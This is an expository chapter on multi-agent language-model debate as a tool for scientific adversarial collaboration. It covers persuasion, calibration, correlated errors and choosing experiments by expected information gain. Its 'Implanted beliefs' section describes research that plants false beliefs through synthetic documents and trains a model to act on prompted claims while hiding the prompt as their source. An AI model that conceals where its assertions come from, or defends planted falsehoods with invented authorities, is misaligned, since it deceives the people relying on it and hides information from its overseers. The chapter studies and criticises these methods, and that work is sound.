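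*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific Reports*) reports similar damage. A single persuasive participant with misleading arguments lowered a system's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or giving simple protective instructions did not reliably help. Looking up documents could make matters worse, because even poor documents made flawed arguments seem more credible. Advocates in a scientific dispute will cite literature constantly, so an arbiter should check whether a cited paper supports the claim.

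An agent's influence can also be out of proportion to its accuracy when every participant is honest. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Al Juboori, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had three models diagnose 1,219 images of crop leaves and name the partner whose reasoning had led them to change a verdict. Grok-4.20-Fast kept its disease verdict throughout on 98.7% of the images, and Qwen-VL credited it with 324 changes. Al Juboori and colleagues conclude that a confident model sways others whether or not it is right.

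The paper's figures only partly support this conclusion. Before the debate, Grok named both the crop and the disease correctly on 32.6% of the images and Qwen-VL on 18.3%, so it made sense for Qwen-VL to adopt Grok's answers. Qwen-VL's accuracy rose to 30.4% after the debate. GPT-4.1's behaviour is better evidence for the conclusion, because it was the most accurate of the three and still credited the much weaker Qwen-VL with 145 changes and Grok with only 122.

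### How much an objection should count

We can only judge whether an agent concedes too easily if we know how much it should change its mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, designed a task where they could calculate this. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. Then they told it another model's answer and how often that model was right. They had invented the other model, so they could set both freely.

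Suppose Gemma has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser that is right with probability a disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

This is above one half exactly when p is greater than a, so Gemma should keep its answer whenever its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy. Against an adviser with 70% accuracy, for example, a confidence of 80% should fall to 63%, which is still high enough for Gemma to keep its answer.

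In the experiment, Gemma needed far more confidence than it should have to keep its answer when an adviser disagreed. When it could not see its earlier answer, it kept that answer more than half the time only if its confidence had been above 0.96, although 0.70 should have been enough. The threshold was 0.92 against an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.77 against one with 50%. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have had no effect. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.10 times for supporting advice.

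Gemma also had the opposite bias. When its earlier answer stayed visible, it changed that answer after opposing advice in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both older OpenAI models, also tended to keep answers they could see.

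An advocate usually has its own earlier messages in its context, so both biases would affect it at the same time. In Kumaran and colleagues' task they largely cancelled, leaving Gemma slightly too confident. But an operator can't rely on them cancelling, because the balance depends on what is in the context. If software shortens a long conversation by dropping the advocate's early arguments, the advocate might suddenly concede much more easily.

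*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to persuade, and that they are far more persuasive when they share that reasoning. Operators therefore have a reason to treat both advocates alike, since if only one can show its reasoning, it may win disputes over the design just because of that advantage.

### When it helps to share confidence

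An obvious remedy is to have each agent state how sure it is, so that the others can discount its guesses. This works best if the agents are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of all the answers a calibrated agent gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort N answers into groups B₁ to B_M by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

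ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 answers with 60% confidence, and is right 60% of the time in both groups. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. A partner that trusted the confident answers more would gain nothing, because they are no more accurate than the others.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found almost this pattern in debates between agents on the same model. Answers given with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those given with confidence of 0.9 or more were right only about 58% of the time. After the agents had read one another's replies, their confidence correlated at just 0.10 with being right and at 0.69 with their own earlier confidence. The exchange did make confidence slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random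 pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 53.5% of the time before the exchange and 60.6% after it, where 50% is chance.

The belief-counting model of Choi and colleagues, in which discussion leaves the average belief unchanged, shows what the scores would have to do. An agent with counts of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one stays at a belief of 0.6 if three of the five answers it reads are correct. Now let a confident answer add two counts instead of one:

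- If only the three correct answers are confident, the belief rises to 9/13, or 0.69.
- If all five are confident, it stays at 9/15, or 0.60.
- If only the two wrong answers are confident, it falls to 6/12, or 0.50.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, extend Choi and colleagues' model in this way and show that weighting by confidence can move a group towards the truth on average. The arithmetic requires only that correct answers carry more confidence than wrong ones. Scores from two copies of the same model are still comparable if both copies overstate their confidence equally. If the models differ, one may report higher numbers overall, and its mistakes would then outweigh the other's correct answers. Calibration puts both models' scores on the same scale.

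Lin and Hooi (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, using pairs of different models and calibrating each model's confidence scores on a separate set of questions with known answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.0% alone on the MMLU knowledge test, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3%. Llama's accuracy fell to 76.7% after an ordinary debate between the two, but rose to 83.4% when they also exchanged calibrated confidence scores. Llama had apparently been deferring to its weaker partner, and the confidence scores prevented this.

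The pair's overall accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, but that comparison overstates the method's benefit because Lin and Hooi settled remaining disagreements at random when there were no scores and took the more confident agent's answer when there were. Calibrated scores did not always help. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-4 reached 69.3% without confidence scores, 73.0% when the researchers adjusted the models' self-reported confidence with one method, and only 67.5% with another.

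Zhu and colleagues instead train the model to report calibrated confidence. For a stated confidence w between 0 and 1, the reward is proportional to log w if the answer is right and to log(1 − w) if it is wrong. An agent that is right with probability p then receives on average

p log w + (1 − p) log(1 − w),

which is highest when w = p, so it does best by reporting its true chance of being right. They also reward correct answers after the agents have read one another's scores, because an agent may ignore good scores or misuse them. On six sets of questions, their methods did better than both ordinary debate and majority voting.

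This calibration requires questions with known answers, and a model calibrated on exam questions may not stay calibrated on an open problem in biology. Sharing confidence scores also leads agents to agree sooner. In Lin and Hooi's debates, it made consensus more frequent, which is undesirable before an experiment has produced any data. But the agents don't need to see each other's scores. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes systems that use confidence only to decide whether to hold a debate. An arbiter could similarly collect each advocate's score without showing it to the opponent, so that neither concedes because of the other's stated confidence.

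### Two debaters that both expect to win

Those studies let agents choose their answers, but when models have to defend an assigned side, their confidence tends to rise during the debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue for or against policy proposals in three rounds of speeches. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its own chance of winning, normally in private. These are the average bets after the first and last speeches, and the share of debates in which both sides finished above 75.

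| Debaters | First bet | Last bet | Both above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75% chance of winning. This is slightly too strong, because each debater bet before reading the opponent's newest speech, and two parties with different information can both reasonably expect to win. The average bet is better evidence. Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated bets must average 50 over many debates, whatever each side knows. An average of 83.3 is therefore 33 points too high. The researchers could not establish who had won, because the models they used as judges gave inconsistent verdicts, both between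 models and sometimes within the same model. This matters little here, because the average can be checked without knowing the winners.

Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at about 65% on average. When the models were told to consider why their opponent might win, their confidence rose by 3 points instead of about 11, though it still started at 67%.

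A model can expect to win a debate without treating its side as true, so these bets don't measure belief in a hypothesis. In an adversarial collaboration, the arbiter could more usefully ask each advocate how likely its registered prediction is to hold. If the two predictions exclude each other, the probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 100%. If they add up to 160%, the arbiter knows before any data arrive that at least one advocate is overconfident.

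Forcing an agent to disagree can also lower the quality of its answers. Lin and Hooi tested an existing set-up in which one agent had to oppose whatever the other answered, and found it less accurate than ordinary debate in seven of eight comparisons. They blame both the opposing agent's wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly and the agents' stubborn defence of those answers. The harm should be smaller when an experiment settles the question. Until it does, the arbiter has only the advocates' behaviour to go on and must decide how much weight to give it.

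### When a concession is evidence

Suppose that an advocate's hypothesis is as likely to be right as wrong. After discussing the evidence, the advocate concedes with probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. If it concedes, the odds against the hypothesis are

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.1) = 6,

or 6 to 1, which makes the hypothesis about 86% likely to be wrong. If the advocate holds out, that is evidence too. It holds out with probability 0.4 when the hypothesis is wrong and 0.9 when it is right, so the odds are 9 to 4 in favour, or about 69%. Its persistence means something because it might have conceded.

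If the operator has told the advocate never to concede, it holds out with probability 1 in both cases, and the odds stay even however long it argues. The odds also stay even if the advocate gives way to any confident partner, conceding with probability 0.6 in both cases. The two transcripts would look like opposites, but the arbiter would learn nothing about the hypothesis from either outcome. Llama came close to this in Nilayam and colleagues' experiment, where it changed its answers about equally often for honest and wrong newcomers.

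An advocate that never concedes may still be useful, because it might identify a missing control condition or a badly chosen stain. The arbiter can judge that objection on its merits and should ignore the advocate's failure to concede.

Disagreement is useful when it responds to evidence. The advocate should be more likely to concede when the evidence goes against its hypothesis than when the evidence supports it, and the opponent's tone should make little difference. The advocate can still hold out for a long time, since before the experiment there may be no evidence that should move it, but it must be able to concede if the evidence goes against its hypothesis.

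Testing an advocate for this is tricky because strong evidence and a confident tone usually occur together. Suppose an advocate ignores the evidence and concedes 60% of the time to opponents that sound confident and 10% of the time to opponents that sound hesitant. If the operator tests it only against confident opponents with strong evidence and hesitant opponents with weak evidence, it will concede at the same rates as the good advocate in the example. To tell the two advocates apart, the operator must also test them against confident opponents with weak evidence and hesitant opponents with strong evidence.

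## Where real disagreement between agents could come from

Even an advocate that concedes for the right reasons disagrees only because it was instructed to, and two copies of one model have little other reason to disagree. An operator could create other sources of disagreement by running the agents on different models, giving them different evidence or training them to hold different beliefs. The operator could also adjust how strongly instructions and rewards push the agents to object.

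Agents that disagree must still respond to evidence. Their disagreement should also expose errors they would otherwise share, because two agents that make the same mistake have no reason to argue about it.

### Different models

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) reports how often agents disagree when nobody tells them to. Two agents had to find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each had a map with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. The researchers paired each of 32 models with a copy of itself, and some of them with other models, then labelled the disagreements in a large sample of the conversations.

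Same-model pairs disagreed less often than mixed pairs (odds ratio 0.60). For example, if mixed pairs disagreed in half their conversations, same-model pairs would disagree in 37.5% of theirs. But when they disagreed, both types of pair were about equally likely to argue about strategy or the meaning of terms rather than about facts such as the position of a wall (odds ratio 0.97).

More disagreement isn't always better. In one conversation, two Grok 3 agents disagreed because one gave a square's row first and the other its column. A pair of different models has a real advantage only if the two make different mistakes.

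Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors. They used two public rankings of models, one from the company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and one from Stanford called Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair, they took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. The average was 42% on Hugging Face, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% on Helm, where it would give 33%.

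Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

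Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed probability that two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each correctly answer 80% of a set of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so c_exp is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42.

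Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. An operator who pairs the two best models available from different developers may therefore get agents whose mistakes are more alike than those of a weaker pair.

Both studies probably overstate how alike the models are. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so even test-takers who had never met would often choose the same ones. Answer keys also contain errors. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. This would happen most often with accurate models, which could explain part of why measured similarity rises with accuracy.

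*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so when the vote was wrong, some model usually had the right answer, though with 15 models some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

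Forecasting studies express the overlap as an effective number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 between different models and concludes that three of them are worth about 1.3, although this formula gives 1.2. The two studies used different questions and measures, so they can't show whether mixing models gains anything. They do suggest that a second model adds much less than a second independent opinion.

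A low correlation between agents' errors can also mislead. In the prediction markets, some agents were instructed to bet against the truth, and their errors correlated at −0.33 with those of the honest agents. An assigned advocate would likewise differ from its opponent because of its instructions, without knowing anything its opponent doesn't. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the models' behaviour instead of counting their providers. An operator could do this by testing candidate models on settled questions from the same field and choosing two that get different questions wrong.

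The choice of arbiter also matters, because an arbiter may favour an advocate that runs on the same model. An arbiter on a third model may still resemble one advocate more than the other. Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models to mark free-text answers from 39 models, and all nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

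The 2026 position paper *Against Homogeneous Consensus* argues that agents trained to be coherent and agreeable reinforce whatever view already dominates a science. It proposes pairing a Proposer, which follows the consensus, with a Challenger, which tries to falsify it. In a simulated discussion of Alzheimer's disease, agents in these roles raised the hypothesis that an infection causes the disease, which the paper says ordinary agents ignore.

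The paper calls the simulation illustrative, and the simulation cannot show how often such a pair would find a neglected hypothesis that is true. The infection hypothesis was already in the literature, so a single agent might have listed it if asked for unpopular explanations. The aim of preserving "irreducible epistemic conflicts" is also a problem, because an adversarial collaboration needs conflicts that data can resolve.

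### Different evidence

Two copies of a model can have good reason to disagree if they have read different things. Suppose both start at even odds between the acid and bacterial explanations of ulcers. One then reads Palmer's biopsy results, and the other reads about the recoveries of Lykoudis's patients. Suppose also that the biopsy results are three times as likely if acid is the cause, and the recoveries are six times as likely if bacteria are the cause (both figures are invented). The first agent should then be 75% confident in acid, and the second 86% confident in bacteria.

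If the agents exchange their documents, the combined odds are 6 to 3 in favour of bacteria, or about 67%, and both should arrive at this figure. If they still disagree, either one of them has overlooked something or they interpret the same evidence differently, and an arbiter can ask which it is.

The agents need to exchange the evidence itself, because their conclusions alone don't show whether any of it was shared. Suppose the second agent had also read Palmer's study, and its odds with that study included were 2 to 1 for bacteria. If the agents combined only their conclusions, they would multiply those odds by the first agent's 3 to 1 for acid and get 3 to 2 for acid. They would wrongly favor acid because they had counted Palmer's study twice.

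Agents are not very good at pooling information. When Davidson and colleagues gave a single agent both halves of a maze map, about two-thirds of the models did roughly as well as with a complete map. But nearly all models did worse when two copies held one half each and had to talk to each other. The agents in Wan and colleagues' discussions also lost many of their facts as they exchanged summaries.

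The opening message affected how well the agents pooled their maps. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 typically opened by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting square and asking for the missing information. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its vaguer style. Two advocates could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on definitions before they discuss a design.

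Once the agents have pooled their evidence and are both 67% confident in bacteria, neither favours acid any more, but the question is still open. In an adversarial collaboration, each agent should therefore propose a test and register its predictions before it sees the other's documents. The agent that had read Palmer might propose more biopsies, while the other might propose a trial of antibiotics. They could then pool their evidence to improve both designs.

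The operator who divides the documents largely decides what the agents will disagree about. Giving one agent everything in favour of acid and the other everything against it would be another form of assigned advocacy, and both agents would be overconfident unless they knew their selection was one-sided. A random division would be fairer but might leave them with almost the same view. No division can supply a fact that is missing from all the documents, or correct a misreading that two copies of a model would share.

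### Implanted beliefs

Fine-tuning can change what a model treats as true, as it did for the partisan agents trained on a Republican's answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a more elaborate version called synthetic document finetuning. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers describe a world in which a chosen false claim is true, with background and supporting reasons.
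2. A language model writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and research papers. They take the claim for granted.
3. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The ordinary pages help to stop the model from mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations.

One false claim implanted in Llama 3.3 70B through training was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The model then applied the claim in tasks that didn't ask about it directly, such as writing software for a smart oven.

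Slocum and colleagues compared this training with prompting, which means stating the claim in the model's instructions. For each claim, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. The prompted models also acted on the claim in ordinary tasks. To test whether models would keep the claim under pressure, the researchers told them that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the critic. Asking trained models to reason for longer had almost no effect on whether they kept it.

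This may explain why assigned advocates drift, since an assignment is also a prompt. The comparison is imperfect, because those prompts were meant to convince a model of a fact, while an advocate's instructions only tell it what to defend.

Implanted beliefs are less robust when they contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Slocum and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. A strict version of this test separated most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones. An open scientific hypothesis is plausible almost by definition, so it should be among the easier claims to implant.

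An agent trained this way would be more misinformed than committed. Hertwig could show Kahneman the experiment that had led him to his view, and Kahneman could look for flaws in it. An agent trained on invented papers would base its view on studies that never took place. In the four-turn debates, the trained models defended their claims with details from the invented world. An advocate for bacteria might reject a control condition because of a replication that nobody ran, and its opponent would waste time looking for that replication.

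The firmness of these beliefs is useful, but it is also a drawback, because an advocate in an adversarial collaboration should be able to give up its hypothesis. Slocum and colleagues wanted to know how deep the beliefs went, so they counted it as a success when a model held on to a false claim against good arguments. Such a model might still accept the result of an experiment it helped design, but keeping its belief through a debate is not evidence that it would.

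The agent would be reporting what its training had taught it, so it would not be lying. But its operator would have arranged for it to state falsehoods, and this would deceive anyone who relied on its statements without knowing about the training. At the least, the arbiter would have to know this too and check every citation, and nobody should use the agent to write up the results.

A newer method makes this concern more pressing. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to treat any claim in a marked field of its instructions as true. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false claims, placing the relevant claim in that field before each document. On simple questions about new claims, the original model acted on the claim without mentioning its instructions in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on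 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

This would be convenient for an adversarial collaboration, because two instances of one trained model could receive opposite hypotheses without further training. But the beliefs held up less well under questioning than those from training on a single claim. The model also invented authorities to support its claims and dismissed the true account as outdated.

In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on a claim without ever naming the prompt as its source, either in its answer or in its written reasoning. They did this because some safety tests require a model to accept a false description of its situation. In a scientific dispute, however, this training would remove the only sign in the transcript that a position had been assigned. Sutradhar and Roger also warn that rewarding this behaviour makes their measure of belief harder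 to trust.

Changing one of a model's beliefs can have wider effects on the model. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on a single claim blurred a model's distinction between real and invented things, a problem their own method mostly avoided. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal and conservative conversations had a weaker effect on less closely related questions, but still changed the models' behaviour in a test of gender bias.

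An operator could avoid the false memories by training each agent only on real papers that favour its hypothesis. The agent could then defend its view with studies that exist. But it could not list everything it had read, so pooling the evidence would be harder than if the papers were in its context.

### Instructions and rewards

An easier approach is to leave the agents' beliefs alone and control how hard they argue. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, built a system with two adjustable settings for debates between two models. The first controls contentiousness. At 0.9 the agents are instructed to challenge each other aggressively, and at 0.5 to build on points of agreement. The second sets the minimum quality of the evidence and arguments that the system accepts.

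After each round, a moderator measures how far apart the agents are. Each agent assigns probabilities to the possible answers, p_A and p_B, and m is their average. The disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = ½ KL(p_A ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_B ‖ m),

where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p log₂(p/m) measures how much p differs from m. D is 0 when the agents assign the same probabilities and 1 when they are certain of different answers. If one gives acid 90% and the other gives it 10%, D is 0.53. When both the disagreement and the remaining uncertainty stop falling, the system lowers contentiousness and demands better evidence. If they stay flat and the evidence is good enough, it ends the debate.

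Chang and Chang tested this on 1,500 medical cases that listed only symptoms. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus together gave the right diagnosis first in 78.6% of cases, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o alone. In a separate comparison, fixing contentiousness at a high or low level lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points, and removing the check on the quality of evidence lowered it by 5.2 points.

Starting with strong opposition and reducing it later therefore worked better than keeping it constant, at least for these diagnoses and these older models. But this schedule would suit an adversarial collaboration badly, because the system lowers contentiousness when talking no longer changes the agents' views, and before an experiment this may only mean that they need data. An operator could instead keep contentiousness high until the design is final and lower it when the results arrive.

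The check on evidence could also do harm. It scores a passage partly by its similarity to the system's representation of what is relevant, so an odd detail, such as the stain Palmer used, might score too low for an agent to mention it.

Rewards during training can change how an agent responds to objections. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) describes a method called Self-Disagreement. A model first answers a question. In a separate context that contains the question and the answer, the same model then argues against that answer, even if it looks correct. The model then returns to its first role, reads the objection, judges whether the objection's answer is right, and gives a final answer.

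A program compares the answers with a key and calculates a reward. Apart from penalties for bad formatting, the reward is

R = βc_S + c_T + 0.4c_v − 0.5(surrender) − 0.5(stubbornness).

Every term except the weight β is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. c_T stands for a correct first answer, c_S for a correct final answer and c_v for a correct ruling. Surrender means giving up a correct answer, and stubbornness means ending up wrong after rejecting a correct one. β is 2 when the first answer and the objection's answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise. The model gets no reward for the objection itself, so it has no incentive to make weak objections that are easy to rule on.

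Abbasloo and Cheng then tested the models on 327 questions with objections from 17 sources, 15 of them other models. The table shows how often, in percent, the models ended up with the correct answer when exactly one side had been right.

| Situation | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Gemma-2 9B, before | Gemma-2 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, objection wrong | 53.3 | 88.9 | 25.1 | 89.5 |
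| Model wrong, objection right | 84.1 | 53.3 | 93.2 | 55.4 |

Before training, both models changed their answers after most objections. Afterwards, they kept their right answers much more often, but also kept many more wrong ones. If each side were right equally often, Qwen's success rate would rise only from 68.7% to 71.1%, while Gemma's would rise from 59% to 72%. Qwen's overall gain of 12.3 points on this test therefore probably depended on how often its first answer was right. But the training did more than make the models change their answers less often. When Abbasloo and Cheng made the original Gemma change its answer as rarely as the trained one, on the same objections, it was still 4.4 to 7.5 points less accurate.

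The figures also show what an arbiter could learn from whether Qwen concedes. Before training, Qwen gave up 84.1% of its wrong answers but also 46.7% of its right ones, so an arbiter who started at even odds should be only 64% confident, after a concession, that Qwen had been wrong. After training, the two rates are 53.3% and 11.1%, and the arbiter should be 83% confident. When Qwen keeps its answer, however, the arbiter should now be only 66% confident that it is right, down from 77% before training.

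Objections that did not address the content of the answer produced between a third and a half of the benefit, so most of the benefit depended on the content of the objection. Objections from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, worked no better in training than those from the model being trained. Abbasloo and Cheng conclude that a model can supply the opposition it needs. But the two models belong to the same family, so objections from a model that makes different mistakes might still have increased the benefit.

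The method also needs questions with known answers. It is an open question whether a model trained on them would be better at judging objections to an experimental design.

### Errors that both agents share

The table compares the sources of disagreement by the two things an adversarial collaboration needs from them.

| Source | Does the disagreement respond to evidence? | Can it expose errors that two copies would share? |
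|---|---|---|
| Different models | Depends on the models | Sometimes, but strong models share many errors |
| Different evidence | Yes, if the agents pool it properly | Yes, if the error comes from missing information |
| Implanted beliefs | Doubtful, because they resist argument | Perhaps, but they add new errors |
| Adjustable contentiousness | Only if evidence controls the dial | Only with knowledge the agents already have |
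| Self-Disagreement training | Better than before on questions with known answers | Only with knowledge the model already has |

Palmer's mistake shows that the way to produce useful disagreement depends on where the missing knowledge is. If a model had learned from old microscopy manuals that his stain shows bacteria poorly, telling an agent to be more contentious might be enough to make it mention this. If the fact appeared only in a document that one agent had read, that difference in evidence would bring it into the discussion. A second model would help if its training had covered the microscopy literature better. An agent with an implanted belief in bacteria would have a reason to distrust Palmer, but it might invent a flaw in his study instead of finding the real one.

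Giving the agents separate evidence looks like the best place to start, because it requires no training and gives each agent reasons that its opponent can inspect. It is also easy to combine with a mixed pair of agents chosen because they make different mistakes. Implanting beliefs seems hardest to justify, since it makes the agents less reliable as sources and the procedure depends on their reliability.

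Even a varied group of models can miss the same thing. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems out of more than 12,000 that all 37 models tested got wrong, and on some of these every model gave the same wrong answer. If the relevant fact is not in any agent's training or documents, for example because nobody has tried a different stain, the agents can find it only by running an experiment.

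## Letting experiments settle the dispute

Two agents that argue only in prose can reach agreement by softening their wording. If each agent instead has to turn its hypothesis into a computer program that predicts the results of experiments, their disagreement no longer depends on wording. When one program predicts that 80% of people will make a certain choice and the other predicts 20%, the 60-point gap remains however the agents describe it, and an experiment can show which prediction was closer.

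Many debate systems lack this step. *Sci-Mind* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Theorist agent that proposes a mathematical model of a practical problem and a Pragmatist agent that criticises it for ignoring the limits of the available data. After each round, a Moderator takes a weighted average of the model's scores for coherence and feasibility. The debate ends when the average stops changing and both scores are high enough. The two agents have competing aims, but they work on a single proposal and never register rival predictions, so no result could favour one over the other.

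### One cycle of an automated adversarial collaboration

Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, built a system that does put rival predictions to a test. They tried it on three theories of how people sort things into categories:

- The Generalized Context Model (GCM) holds that people remember the examples they have seen and compare new items with them.
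- RULEX holds that people look for a simple rule and memorise the exceptions.
- SUSTAIN holds that people group similar items into clusters and start a new cluster when an item doesn't fit.

Suppose people learn to sort drawings of insects into two families. One family has long legs and the other has short legs, except that one short-legged insect with a striped back belongs to the long-legged family. They then see a new short-legged insect with almost the same stripes. GCM predicts that many people will put it in the long-legged family because it resembles a member they remember. A simple version of RULEX predicts that they will follow the rule and put it in the short-legged family, because it isn't the exception they memorised.

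The system looks for cases like this and tests them in a repeating cycle:

1. The user sets up one language-model agent for each theory and gives it the theory's main claim.
2. A tool called GeCCo has a language model, here Anthropic's Sonnet 4, write programs that express each theory. The user can also supply programs written by hand.
3. Software runs the programs and summarises where their predictions diverge.
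4. The agents read this summary and propose new experiments, each trying to separate its own theory from the others as sharply as possible. Software discards badly formed proposals and adds the rest to a pool.
5. Software calculates how informative each experiment in the pool should be and selects the best one.
6. The system registers the predictions, obtains the results and updates the probability of each theory.
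7. The agents interpret the results and criticise the rival theories. They may also revise their programs' parameters and add or change secondary claims. Then the next cycle begins.

After the last cycle, the system weighs the experimental results and the debate record to decide which theory has the most support.

The agents argue only when they propose experiments and discuss results. An agent therefore can't talk its opponent out of a prediction before the test, when premature convergence does the most harm. Unlike Kahneman and Hertwig, the agents don't have to agree on a design, because a calculation determines which of their proposals is used.

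### Expected information gain

That calculation uses the expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses that an experiment is predicted to bring. For an experiment d with possible results y, it is

EIG(d) = H(P) − Σ_y P(y | d) · H(P_y).

P stands for the current probabilities of the hypotheses, and P_y for what they would become after result y. P(y | d) is the chance of that result, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by their current probabilities. H is the entropy used earlier for models' answers, but with base-2 logarithms, so it is measured in bits.

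Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit. An experiment can therefore yield between 0 bits, if both hypotheses make the same predictions about it, and 1 bit, if it is certain to decide between them.

Suppose that GCM and RULEX are equally likely before anyone classifies the striped insect. The GCM program predicts that a person will put the insect in the long-legged family with probability 0.8, and the RULEX program gives a probability of 0.2. If the first person chooses that family, GCM becomes 80% likely; otherwise, RULEX does. Either way, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits, so the expected gain from asking one person is about 0.28 bits.

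Random responses reduce this gain. If 40% of responses are random and split evenly between the two families, a prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, and 0.2 becomes 0.32. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the programs hardly disagree.

| Predictions | Probability of the favoured theory after one response | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
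|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| The same, with 40% random responses | 68% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 55% | 0.993 | 0.007 |

One response in the first case is worth more than 38 responses in the last, so stance drift can make an experiment much less informative. In the ulcer example, the advocate for bacteria retreated to the claim that they play a minor part in a few cases, which moved the dispute from something like the first row towards the last. Software that calculates the gain for every proposed design would detect this before anyone paid for an experiment.

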